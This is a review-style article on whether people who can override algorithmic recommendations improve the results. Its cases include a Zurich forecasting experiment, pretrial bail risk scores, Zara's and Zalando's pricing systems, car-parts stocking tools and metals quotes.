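The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high-school pupils had done in a national maths test. They gave each prediction as a percentile, where a pupil at the 70th percentile had done better than 70 percent of test-takers. They had nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject, family background and how many friends were not going to college. They also received an estimate, and could choose whether it came from a statistical model or from another person who had done the task earlier. The experimenters told participants, truthfully, that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, but did not tell them that the human estimates had been selected to be within two percentiles of the model's for every pupil.

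For 108 participants, the estimate from their chosen source became their final answer. The other 184 found the estimate filled in and could change it as much as they liked. Everyone chose a source four times, once before each block of five pupils. Accurate predictions earned a bonus, but participants did not learn how accurate they had been during the experiment.

| | Could not change the estimate | Could change it |
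|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error of the final predictions, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to change the estimate made the model more popular and people more confident, but it made the predictions slightly worse. All three differences were statistically significant (p-values of 0.01, 0.008 and 0.04).

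People with the final say changed 63 percent of the estimates, typically by about 11 percentiles. They changed the model's estimates as often as the other person's, but by slightly less (10.5 percentiles compared with 11.4). The two sets of estimates were nearly identical, so people were apparently responding to whether an estimate was labeled as the model's or the other person's.

Because the average error rose by only 0.6 percentiles, the good and bad changes must have almost cancelled out. By a rough calculation, about 54 percent of the total movement was away from the pupil's true score and 46 percent was towards it. People who had little idea which way to move the estimate would produce roughly the same split.

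Sele and Chugunova found that people were slightly less likely to change the worst estimates, where a human monitor might still have been worthwhile. About a quarter of the estimates were off by at least 26 percentiles. People changed 60 percent of these, compared with 64 percent of the others, and made smaller changes when they did. The researchers conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

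That conclusion seems too broad. Everyone saw the same 20 pupils, so the result for large errors depends on about five of them. It is also unclear how anyone could have spotted these errors. The model used the same nine facts, so a very large error probably meant that a pupil had done surprisingly well or badly for someone with that profile. Unlike the life-support students, these participants had no contrary evidence to check, so leaving such an estimate alone would not count as automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition. The experiment shows that the final say does little good when the person has no information beyond what the model used. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that people with more expertise or information might do better, although they suspect that experts would ignore more of the good advice.

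### Authority and acceptance

In *We and It*, an earlier review of 118 experiments, Chugunova and Sele (2020) tried to explain why some studies find that people avoid algorithms and others find that they over-rely on them. They suggested that the difference depends partly on who has the authority to decide. People seem willing to use algorithmic support, even too much, but resist handing over the decision completely.

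Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, had found something similar with the same task of predicting maths scores. Their participants chose between using a model and forecasting without help. According to Sele and Chugunova, people were more willing to use the model, and more confident, if they could make small corrections to it.

The seven-point rise in the Zurich experiment fits this pattern. However, 66 percent chose the model when they could not change its answer, which seems odd if people resist giving up authority. The explanation may be that these participants had to give up the decision anyway, and could only choose whether it went to a model or a stranger. The task may also have favoured the model, because the review found that people accept machines more readily for work that seems analytical than for work that seems social.

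Sele and Chugunova describe their result as a trade-off, in which human oversight increases the use of algorithms but reduces accuracy. The extra use had no value in their experiment because the algorithm and the alternative were equally good, but elsewhere the model might be much better. If giving people the final say always reduced accuracy by 0.6 percentiles and led another 7 percent of people to use the model, the gain would offset the loss only if the alternative were at least about nine percentiles worse than the model. The final say would be easier to justify where most people would otherwise refuse to use the model at all. The finding by Dietvorst and colleagues also suggests a compromise, letting people change the forecast only a little. That would limit the damage from bad changes, but also the benefit when someone does know better.

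### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Bail judges often know things that an algorithm doesn't, because they see the person face to face. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses soon after an arrest between a *signature bond*, which requires no payment, and *cash bail*, which requires a deposit before release. This decision doesn't fully determine who is released. Some people given cash bail pay the deposit, and some given a signature bond stay in jail because another authority has asked the jail to hold them.

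In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from a trial of the Public Safety Assessment. This formula uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula turns the three scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. In the trial, the researchers chose at random which cases the judge would decide with the assessment and which without it.

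The researchers could work out the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. Readers can therefore compare how often the judge disagreed with it in each group, using the counts in a preprint of the same paper by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
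| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Either | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

The judge agreed with 70 percent of the recommendations without seeing them and 76 percent when shown them. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.7 to 9.5 points. A working court would have only the right-hand column, so the 76 percent could be mistaken for heavy reliance. The judge also did not accept recommendations automatically, overriding almost half of those for cash bail.

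The recommendation had more effect on which defendants had to pay bail than on how many did. The judge set cash bail in about 25 percent of cases in both groups. Always following the recommendation would have raised this to 36 percent.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons that have little to do with the information in it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as a default that people are reluctant to reject, as when a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. Albright compared bail decisions in which judges did and did not receive recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. This could be because a recommendation makes a judge less liable for a mistake. The effect in Dane County looks smaller, but it is an average that includes clear cases as well as marginal ones. Incorrect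 support from a supposed AI system also affected how people judged defendants in two experiments by Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*.

### Counting mistakes that nobody sees

It is much harder to establish whether the recommendation helped than whether the judge followed it. A judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested for a new crime, which the court finds out about. The other is to set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that mistake, because the person never received the signature bond. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Because of it, researchers cannot directly use the accuracy formula from the first section, which requires knowing whether each output was right.

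Randomisation gets around part of the problem. These invented figures show how, for two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 170 | 150 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 580 | 600 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

The first kind of mistake fell by 20. The second kind is somewhere among the 250 people in each group who faced cash bail. But because chance alone decided who went into which group, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In the second group, 20 more of these people received one. So 20 fewer of them must have faced cash bail, and the judge made 40 fewer mistakes in all. In general:

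change in mistakes = change in signature bonds followed by an arrest − change in signature bonds not followed by one

This gives only the difference between the groups, not the number of mistakes in either. In the first group, anywhere from 20 to 250 of the cash bails could have been unnecessary.

The method assumes that showing the judge the recommendation affects what defendants do after their hearing only by changing the judge's decision. It also assumes that the recommendation in one case doesn't affect the next case. The second assumption is less certain, since the same judge decided cases with and without recommendations and might have learned what the formula tends to recommend. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this assumption more credible.

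Judging how the formula would do alone is harder still, because it never decided a case. The researchers can ignore the cases in which the judge and the formula agreed, since replacing the judge would change nothing there. Among the cases where the recommendation was hidden, that leaves 195 people who received a signature bond although the formula recommended cash bail, and 89 who received cash bail although the formula recommended a signature bond. The court knows what the 195 did next, but not what the 89 would have done on a signature bond.

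Suppose that 60 of the 195 were arrested again. Letting the formula decide would have avoided those 60 mistakes but added 135 unnecessary cash bails. The effect on the other 89 can only be bounded by taking the two extremes:

| If the 89 had received signature bonds | Change in signature bonds followed by an arrest | Change in unnecessary cash bails | Change in all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrests | −60 | +46 | −14 |
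| A new arrest in every case | +29 | +135 | +164 |

In this example, the formula would certainly have led to more unnecessary cash bail, but it could have made slightly fewer mistakes in total than the judge, or many more. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate best and worst cases like these. They narrow the range by using data from both groups and what they know about each person, then allow for sampling error.

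### What the trial found

Showing judges the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of mistake or to the total. The researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial data so far could still have missed a useful effect. Based on the group sizes and a new-arrest rate of about 25 percent, the margin of error for the total is roughly seven percentage points either way. Agreement with the recommendation rose by only 5.6 points, so even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake, the improvement might not have been statistically significant.

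The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, both overall and among non-white and male arrestees. The two generally did not differ significantly in signature bonds followed by a new arrest.

Whether the judge or the formula did better therefore depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a signature bond followed by an arrest. In the invented example, the formula's best case was 60 fewer of those arrests and 46 more unnecessary cash bails. Even then, the judge would be better if each unnecessary cash bail counted for more than 60/46, or about 1.3, times as much as one of those arrests. For the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues put this threshold at 1.78 for new crimes, allowing for sampling error. Their preprint gives 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Below these thresholds, neither the judge nor the formula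 was clearly better at any ratio they tried.

The researchers summarise this by saying that the formula's decisions are less accurate than the judge's. But if the two mistakes count equally, the overall result clearly favours the judge only for violent crime. The thresholds also depend on the method. In the March 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the threshold for missed court dates was 0.66, based on the same number of cases. In that version, the researchers also note that they had not corrected for testing many outcomes and groups, which makes chance findings more likely.

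The formula was also stricter than the judge, and a stricter rule will usually produce more unnecessary cash bail even if it ranks people by risk just as well. Much of the difference might disappear if the county raised its threshold for recommending cash bail. The comparison is a reasonable test of handing decisions to the system as the county had configured it, but a poor test of whether the judge or the formula better predicts who will get into trouble. The researchers also gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and the same applies to it because it too was stricter than the judge.

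The analysis is also limited because it counts cash bail as correct whenever a signature bond would have led to an arrest, even if cash bail would not have prevented that arrest.

All of these results come from interim data on about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. In its software documentation on CRAN, an archive of statistical packages, the trial team writes that it had only half of the planned follow-up period for an earlier analysis of almost the same data, and that it used the data "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The abstract of the 2025 paper presents the findings without this warning, so readers may take them as firmer than they are.

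### Most judges, and the other tenth

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examined a different court and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. The outcome measured was misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime before trial.

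The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct with what would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill from strictness, which the Dane County comparison does not. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in how many people to release would do as well as the algorithm, while one who disagreed about which people were risky would do better or worse.

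This study had the same problem of missing outcomes, because judges had detained some of the people the algorithm would have released. But cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. For example, suppose the algorithm would release everyone in a low-scoring group, and judges who release 80, 85, 90 and 95 percent of that group see misconduct among 10, 11, 12 and 13 percent of those they release. Extending the trend suggests that releasing the whole group would lead to misconduct among 14 percent. A judge who released the same number of people overall, but had misconduct among 16 percent of them, would have done two percentage points worse than the algorithm.

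Angelova and colleagues report in their 2023 working paper that overriding the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15 percent increase. Nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides that were no better than random, while 10 percent beat the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers used other ways of extending the line, other definitions of misconduct, or different groups of defendants.

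The judges in that 10 percent were hard to tell apart from the others. They had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, and some were strict and some lenient. The one clear difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled judges, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court could not use override rates to identify which judges were helping.

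The difference seems to come from how the judges used information that the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the data. Skilled judges did better than their predicted decisions, which suggests they were adding something useful from the hearing or the file. Less skilled judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they were adding was mostly noise. These judges gave too much weight to some facts, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to others that predicted misconduct better. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

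In a survey, the skilled judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on monetary bail, while the less skilled judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, and judges may not report their reasons accurately. But it fits the Zurich experiment, where people had no extra information and their changes did not help. It also suggests that having extra information is not enough, since all the judges could see the defendant and most still did worse than the algorithm.

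The comparison assumes that judges were trying only to minimise misconduct at their chosen release rate. A judge who releases a slightly riskier defendant for some other reason, such as a sick child at home, would look unskilled. The researchers reply that the law in this court allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. That is a good reason to evaluate them on misconduct alone, but it doesn't show that every bad override was a prediction error.

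Taken at face value, the results suggest that automating release decisions in this city would reduce misconduct but lose the contribution of its best judges. A court could try to let only those judges override the algorithm, but to identify them it would need many cases for each judge and would have to trust estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released.

### Why overriding teaches people so little

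Judges have even less information than the researchers. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, of the business school ESMT Berlin, built a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine and has to learn how good it is. Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* explains that the person makes the best choice they can each time, and trusts the machine more if they follow it and it turns out to be right. But some choices prevent the person from finding out whether the machine was right, so their trust can't change. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may not learn whether the machine was right to recommend one.

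A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. A new machine alerts a doctor to possible cancers. If the machine is good, 80 percent of its alerts are right, and if it is poor, 20 percent are. The doctor initially thinks the machine is equally likely to be good or poor, has no other information about the patient, and does a biopsy if the chance of cancer seems to be at least 40 percent.

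| Biopsy results so far | Probability that the machine is good | Chance of cancer at the next alert | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Biopsy |
| One cancer | 80% | 68% | Biopsy |
| One false alarm | 20% | 32% | No biopsy |

After a false alarm on the first biopsy, the doctor ignores the next alert. Without a biopsy there is no result, so the probability that the machine is good stays at 20 percent and the doctor ignores every later alert too, however good the machine is.

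Even a good machine has a 20 percent chance of starting with a false alarm. Including later runs of bad luck, the chance that the doctor eventually gives up on a good machine is 25 percent. The doctor will always eventually recognize a poor machine. A doctor who ignores a good machine in this way has weighed all the evidence correctly and does not dislike machines, but would seem to an observer to have algorithm aversion. In practice the doctor might get another chance to learn, because an untreated cancer may become apparent later or there may be another reason to do a biopsy.

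When a judge sets cash bail or detains a defendant, nobody can find out whether a signature bond would have been fine. In Dane County, the judge overrode the recommendation 232 times when it was on view. In 162 of those cases the judge chose a signature bond and could in principle find out how it turned out. In the other 70 the judge set cash bail and could not learn whether that was necessary. The same is true when a judge follows a recommendation for cash bail. The only mistakes a judge can see are therefore cases of too much leniency, which might make some judges stricter over time, as the less skilled judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were after a shocking case.

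Gurkan recommends that people continually take a machine's advice into account so that they keep learning about it. That is difficult when following the advice could mean an unnecessary biopsy or a dangerous release. A court can also learn from differences between its judges' decisions. When a lenient judge releases people whom a stricter colleague would have detained, the outcomes provide information that the stricter judge lacks. Angelova and colleagues used this comparison to evaluate judges, and a court could use it to give them feedback. The court would still have to test whether the feedback improved the judges' overrides.

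## Shop managers who can overrule prices and stock orders

A retailer can ignore some of its managers' overrides at random and see what happens, an experiment that would be hard to justify in a court. At least two retailers have tried it. Most only see how often managers disagree with the software, as Zara did when it gave its managers a new pricing system.

### Clearance sales at Zara

At the end of each season Zara, the Spanish clothing chain, holds a clearance sale of about ten to twelve weeks. One manager for each country decides every week how far to cut prices, and may have hundreds to set. Managers used to work from a report that showed how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If 300 jumpers were left and 25 sold each week, they would last 12 weeks. If only six weeks of the sale remained, the manager would usually cut the price. Managers also cut prices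 to merge two price groups, which left fewer decisions for later weeks because the company's rules kept merged groups together. They generally aimed to sell at least 90 percent of the stock.

A shop can earn more by leaving some of its stock unsold. Suppose it has 100 coats and would sell 70 at €40 or 90 at €30. The higher price brings in €2,800 and leaves 30 coats, while the lower one meets the 90 percent target but brings in €2,700. Zara's new system forecast demand and recommended the prices that would maximise revenue. In a 2008 trial in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Managers still made the final decision, and their pay rose with the revenue they generated. Zara expected them to follow the advice.

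In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined seven sales campaigns from 2010 to 2013, with 374,366 price observations. The table shows what managers did in the earliest campaign.

| | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

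Often the system recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was almost 20 percent.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca tested two explanations. One was that managers paid more attention to visible stock than to revenue. The new system's screen copied the old reports, so it displayed stock and sales prominently. For each additional week that the stock would last, managers in both kinds of country were about one percentage point more likely to depart from the recommendation. Their departures were also larger. The old rule would produce this pattern, but managers might also have good reason to doubt the forecast for a product that is hardly selling. The researchers acknowledge that records of this kind can't prove which bias caused the departures.

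The other explanation was that managers with too many prices to review simplified the job. In countries with Zara's own stores, each additional price category within a product group made a departure from the system's advice 2.6 points more likely. In franchise countries, it made a departure 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for this is weaker. When managers in either group departed from the advice, they typically used one category fewer than the system recommended. A heavier workload therefore seems to have led some managers to return to their old shortcut and others to leave more of the work to the system. The researchers suggest that managers of Zara's own stores, who worked together at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves.

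In summer 2011, Zara then added a revenue measure to the screen, which showed clearance revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock was worth at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the advice. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the advice about 9.5 points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The measure probably means little to a manager without a comparison, such as seeing that a score of 43 was 47 a year ago.

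This evidence is only suggestive, because Zara made each change everywhere at once and the managers in the comparison group had helped to design it. The rate of following the advice rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed it least and fell by 4.7 among those who had followed it most. Part of that pattern could be chance, since people with an unusually high or low season tend to be closer to average in the next one, but that can't so easily explain the average increase. Even afterwards, managers followed fewer than 70 percent of recommendations on average.

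The study also doesn't measure what each override cost. Revenue improved as managers followed more of the advice, and the 2008 trial gives a reason to think the advice was good, but some overrides may have been right. To find out, Zara would have had to block some overrides.

### Parts that the merchant wanted to keep

An American car-parts retailer blocked some of its merchants' overrides of a tool that flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, describes the result. The tool forecast demand from local car registrations, weather and sales histories. The merchants, who chose the stock, rejected more than half of its choices and kept the parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why these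 choices are difficult. A car has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and customers who need one will not wait for it.

For 12 months, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The experiment therefore compared a tool that merchants could overrule with the same tool making the final decision, a kind of comparison that most of the laboratory studies lacked. Following the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

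The effect of the merchants' overrides varied widely between products, which the overall figure does not show. Overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent for parts in the growth stage (those fairly new to the market), but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the great majority.

The researchers' explanation is that merchants have information the tool lacks. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The retailer therefore has almost no sales history for these parts, but the manufacturer knows how they are selling. Merchants told the researchers that they often discussed this kind of information with suppliers. A merchant might therefore know that a new brake sensor fails early well before the tool has any sales data to learn from.

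This is plausible, but the reported results don't show how much of the gain came from those conversations. The tool may predict poor sales for a part with no history even if its prospects are good. If so, a simple rule against removing new parts might have produced some of the same gain without anyone calling a supplier. Comparing merchants' choices with such a rule would show how much their knowledge contributed.

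A later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), instead let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to decide the stock. This raised profits by 4.92 percent compared with automation alone.

According to the appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, the merchants changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of established products. Nearly all the net benefit of these changes came from the 20 percent of products that earned the most, and the changes reduced profits for several groups of low-margin products. Merchants cut the average squared forecast error by about 60 percent on new products but barely changed it on established ones.

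Merchants lowered profits in an experiment where they overrode more than half of the tool's choices, and raised them in one where they changed about four fifths of the forecasts. It may be better for people to correct an algorithm's inputs and leave its decisions alone. A merchant who has heard that a part will sell better than expected can enter that fact without also having to judge shelf space and storage costs. But the experiments covered different decisions and products, so the difference in results may have other causes.

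### The study with a 48 percent override rate

Jen Choi, Ewelina Forker, Isabella Grabner and Karen Sedatole describe a similar decision in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. They studied a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, but whose typical store has room for only 25,000. A model recommends which parts to stock, and a handful of managers can override it. In the one product category the researchers examined, managers did so about 48 percent of the time.

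It is unclear whether this is the company that Kesavan and Kushwaha studied. The published accounts don't name either retailer. *Predictive Analytics* (2023), from AICPA & CIMA, the accounting body that sponsored the research, describes the company only as a large US-based car-parts retailer, which fits both. The studies had different researchers and examined different decisions, as one tool flags parts for removal and the other recommends what to stock. It would be safer not to treat the studies as evidence from two companies until someone establishes that the companies were different.

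The managers made the right decision 53 percent of the time, by accepting a good recommendation or correcting a bad one. In about 10 percent of cases they failed to step in when they might have improved the result, and in 38 percent they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have. If 38 of every 48 overrides were mistakes, about one in five was right.

The earlier formula makes this look worse. If the model was right in all of those 38 cases, it would have been right about 80 percent of the time by itself, compared with 53 percent after the managers' changes. The managers would have overridden about 47 percent of right recommendations and 50 percent of wrong ones, so their choice of which to override would have been close to random. The 80 percent is an upper estimate, because some managers may have changed a wrong recommendation in the wrong direction.

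The researchers put more emphasis on the cases where overriding helped, which were new products and those with unpredictable demand. Managers overrode only slightly more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10 percent higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one. If the rate for the older part were 48 percent, the rate for the new one would be about 50 percent. So the managers may have had useful knowledge about new parts, but they overrode almost as often when they had no such knowledge.

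Managers also considered the interests of store owners. When they overrode the model, they reduced the stock 7 percent of the time for company-owned stores and 37 percent of the time for independently owned ones. Independent owners worried more about cash and suspected that the model was a way to sell them more parts. According to FM magazine, managers who accommodated them often left out parts that would probably have sold.

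### Orders and prices that go ahead without the manager

All the managers so far could change what the software recommended, but stopping something that will happen unless they intervene is a different job. Despite its title, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on shop managers' ordering, studies decision support as defined here. Its abstract describes recommendations on when and how much to order, which managers could follow or not, and presumably no order goes out if the manager does nothing. Li, Wang and Xu (2025) also call the software a recommendation system in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, which seems to be a later version of the work.

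Managers delayed orders that the system recommended and placed orders when it recommended none. When they did follow a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity. They were also more likely to follow the system when demand was hard to forecast and its advice was poor than when demand was steady and its advice was good. The researchers call this a *compliance trap*. In the air traffic experiments, by contrast, people gave more weight to the better aid. The difference may arise because managers feel they don't need help with a task that looks easy.

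At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and the resulting price applies automatically unless someone intervenes. Category managers can propose a deeper discount, which other managers approve in batches that may contain thousands of products. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that managers' prices made up about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue.

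Seven percent is far below the 39 percent of recommendations that managers rejected in countries with Zara's own stores. A default price probably makes people override less, since leaving it alone takes no work. But an average Zalando category contains about 39,000 products, too many for its managers to review, so they picked those where they thought they could improve on the algorithm. The two companies differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how much the default matters.

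Huelden and colleagues, most of whom worked at Zalando, ran two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of the managers' discounts. To limit the risk, the pilot included only discounts that the company's forecasts ranked in the worse half. It covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. Blocking the discounts raised prices by 30 percent and cut revenue by 60 percent, but profits rose by 237 percent. The profit increase is less dramatic than it sounds because the percentage is measured from a small base, since some of these products made money with the discounts in place and others lost it.

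The larger experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every kind of discount. Among products for which managers had set a discount, revenue fell by 38 percent, with no significant change in profit. The average effect on profit again combined opposite effects. Profits fell when the experiment blocked discounts that the forecasts ranked in the better half and seemed to rise when it blocked the others, although the rise was not statistically significant.

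The discounts were bad partly because managers chose a single discount for all countries, while the algorithm could set a different one in each. A 40 percent discount on winter boots might make sense in Spain in February but needlessly reduce revenue in Sweden. A manager who knows about a trend in one market could therefore still lower overall profits.

The experiments also lasted only two weeks. A coat that doesn't sell at the higher price in that time may need a larger discount later. Unless Zalando's measure of profit already allows for this, two weeks may be too short to judge a discount intended to clear stock.

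### Dividing the quotes between salesperson and model

Shop managers see the same products week after week. By contrast, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer's *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* studies an American metals retailer where customers ask for particular pieces of metal, often cut to order, and a salesperson prices each request. The salesperson might learn on the phone that an order is urgent and charge more, but a model relying on the order form would not have that information.

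The researchers built a separate model of each salesperson. Each model learned how that person had priced earlier requests and applied the same policy every time, rather than searching for the most profitable price. Because people are inconsistent, a consistent copy of someone's judgment can do better than the person.

For eight working days, salespeople entered their own price for each quote and then received an email. For a random 58 percent of quotes, the email included the model's price, which the salesperson could accept, edit or ignore. No quote went to a customer until the salesperson sent it, so this was decision support. Average profit per item was $105.11 when the email included the model's price and $94.16 when it did not, an increase of more than 11 percent (p = 0.033).

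Salespeople moved towards the model's price on only 19 percent of items. When they couldn't see that price, they still moved towards it on 14 percent, just by reconsidering, so the recommendation changed what they did on about 5 percent of items. This seems too little to raise profits by 11 percent. Customers also accepted more of the items whose prices the salesperson hadn't changed, 52 percent in the recommendation group compared with 45 percent in the other group. Some of these items were in the same quote as one with a changed price, and customers usually accept or reject the whole quote, which could explain some of the difference. It is hard to see how else an ignored recommendation could have persuaded a customer, so part of the gain may have been luck.

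The company would not let the pricing model set prices by itself, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated this with 11,621 quotes from the second half of 2016 and a statistical model of how customers respond to prices. Letting the pricing model set every price raised expected profits by 4.9 percent compared with the salespeople's own prices. Expected profits rose most, by 7.8 percent, when a second algorithm sent 68 percent of quotes to the pricing model and the rest to a salesperson. Salespeople tended to get the unusual quotes, such as those with many items or extreme weights.

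No customer received a price under the divided system. The simulation also overestimated what the salespeople earned by about 3 percent, which is roughly the divided system's advantage over full automation. The advantage may still be real, since the same error may affect both figures, but a live test is needed to confirm it.

The table compares who acts in each case.

| System | If the manager or salesperson does nothing | What the researchers studied | Result |
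|---|---|---|---|
| Zara's clearance prices | The recommendation waits for a decision | A revenue figure with last year's for comparison | Franchise managers followed about 9.5 points more of the advice |
| Car-parts removal, where the company ignored overrides | The tool's choice takes effect, even if the merchant objects | Following merchants' overrides instead | Profitability 5.77% lower |
| Convenience-store orders | Presumably no order goes out | Introducing recommendations | Managers changed both timing and quantity |
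| Zalando's prices | The algorithm's price applies | Blocking all managers' discounts | No significant change in profit |
| Metal quotes, experiment | No quote goes out | Showing the model's price | Profit per item about 11% higher |
| Metal quotes, simulation | The model prices 68% of quotes and the rest wait for a salesperson | Dividing quotes between them | Expected profit 7.8% higher |

### Telling knowledge from habit

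The best reason for a manager to override the software is having relevant information that it lacks. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a model successfully predicts whether someone will go to the cinema on a given night but cannot take into account that the person broke a leg that morning. The difficulty for a firm is that a manager following an old routine may feel just as sure as one who has such information.

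A firm can test whether overrides help by blocking them in a small, random share of stores and comparing results for different kinds of product. If the car-parts retailer had looked only at its average, it might have abolished overrides and lost the 23 percent gain on new parts. Blocking does mean ignoring some managers who are right, but without it the firm can't see what would have happened if they had accepted the software's choice.

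For forecasts, a firm can do part of this with its existing records. Let *E* be the variance of the algorithm's errors, *M* the variance of the manager's changes, and *C* the covariance between the two, which is negative if the manager tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Kesavan and colleagues point out that

variance of the final errors = *E* + *M* + 2*C*

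The changes therefore reduce the variance only if *C* is below −*M*/2. For example, suppose each forecast is wrong by 10 units, half of them too high and half too low, and the manager always changes it by 6. Then *E* is 100 and *M* is 36. A manager who picks the right direction 60 percent of the time has some real knowledge, but *C* is only −12, so the variance rises from 100 to 112. To break even, the manager would have to be right 65 percent of the time. In their data, *M* was 2,361 and *C* was −2,065, well below −*M*/2, so the merchants' changes reduced the variance by 1,768.

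Passing the test shows that merchants knew something the algorithm hadn't used, but that information may have been in the company's database all along. A firm could check by predicting each manager's changes from the data and seeing whether the actual changes do better than the predicted ones, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. If the predicted changes do just as well, the firm can build them into the software.

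Overrides that depend on something irrelevant probably come from habit or bias. The metals salespeople tended to set lower margins before reaching their monthly bonus target than after it, although the target had nothing to do with the customer. They were also less likely to follow the model after a day of good sales. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that supermarket staff ordered less than the system proposed after a product had sold out. A shop that had only 14 cases of yoghurt can't have sold more than 14, even if customers wanted 18, so staff who treat recorded sales as the whole demand will order too little and run out again.

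The size of an override is a less reliable clue to whether it will help. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer simulated a simpler rule that kept the salesperson's price only if it was far from the model's. Expected profits were 6.7 percent higher than with the salespeople's prices alone, which suggests that large departures often had a good reason. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets analysed about 147,000 forecasts and found that large reductions usually improved them, whereas increases were more likely to make them worse. Overall, people's changes helped for only just over half of the products.

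At Zara, however, managers often made large cuts where the system recommended none, apparently following the old rule about stock. The difference may lie in what the software was trained to do. The metals model copied each salesperson's usual practice, so a large gap between its recommendation and the salesperson's decision meant that the salesperson was doing something unusual. Zara's system was designed to depart from usual practice, so a manager could differ widely from it just by continuing to work the old way.

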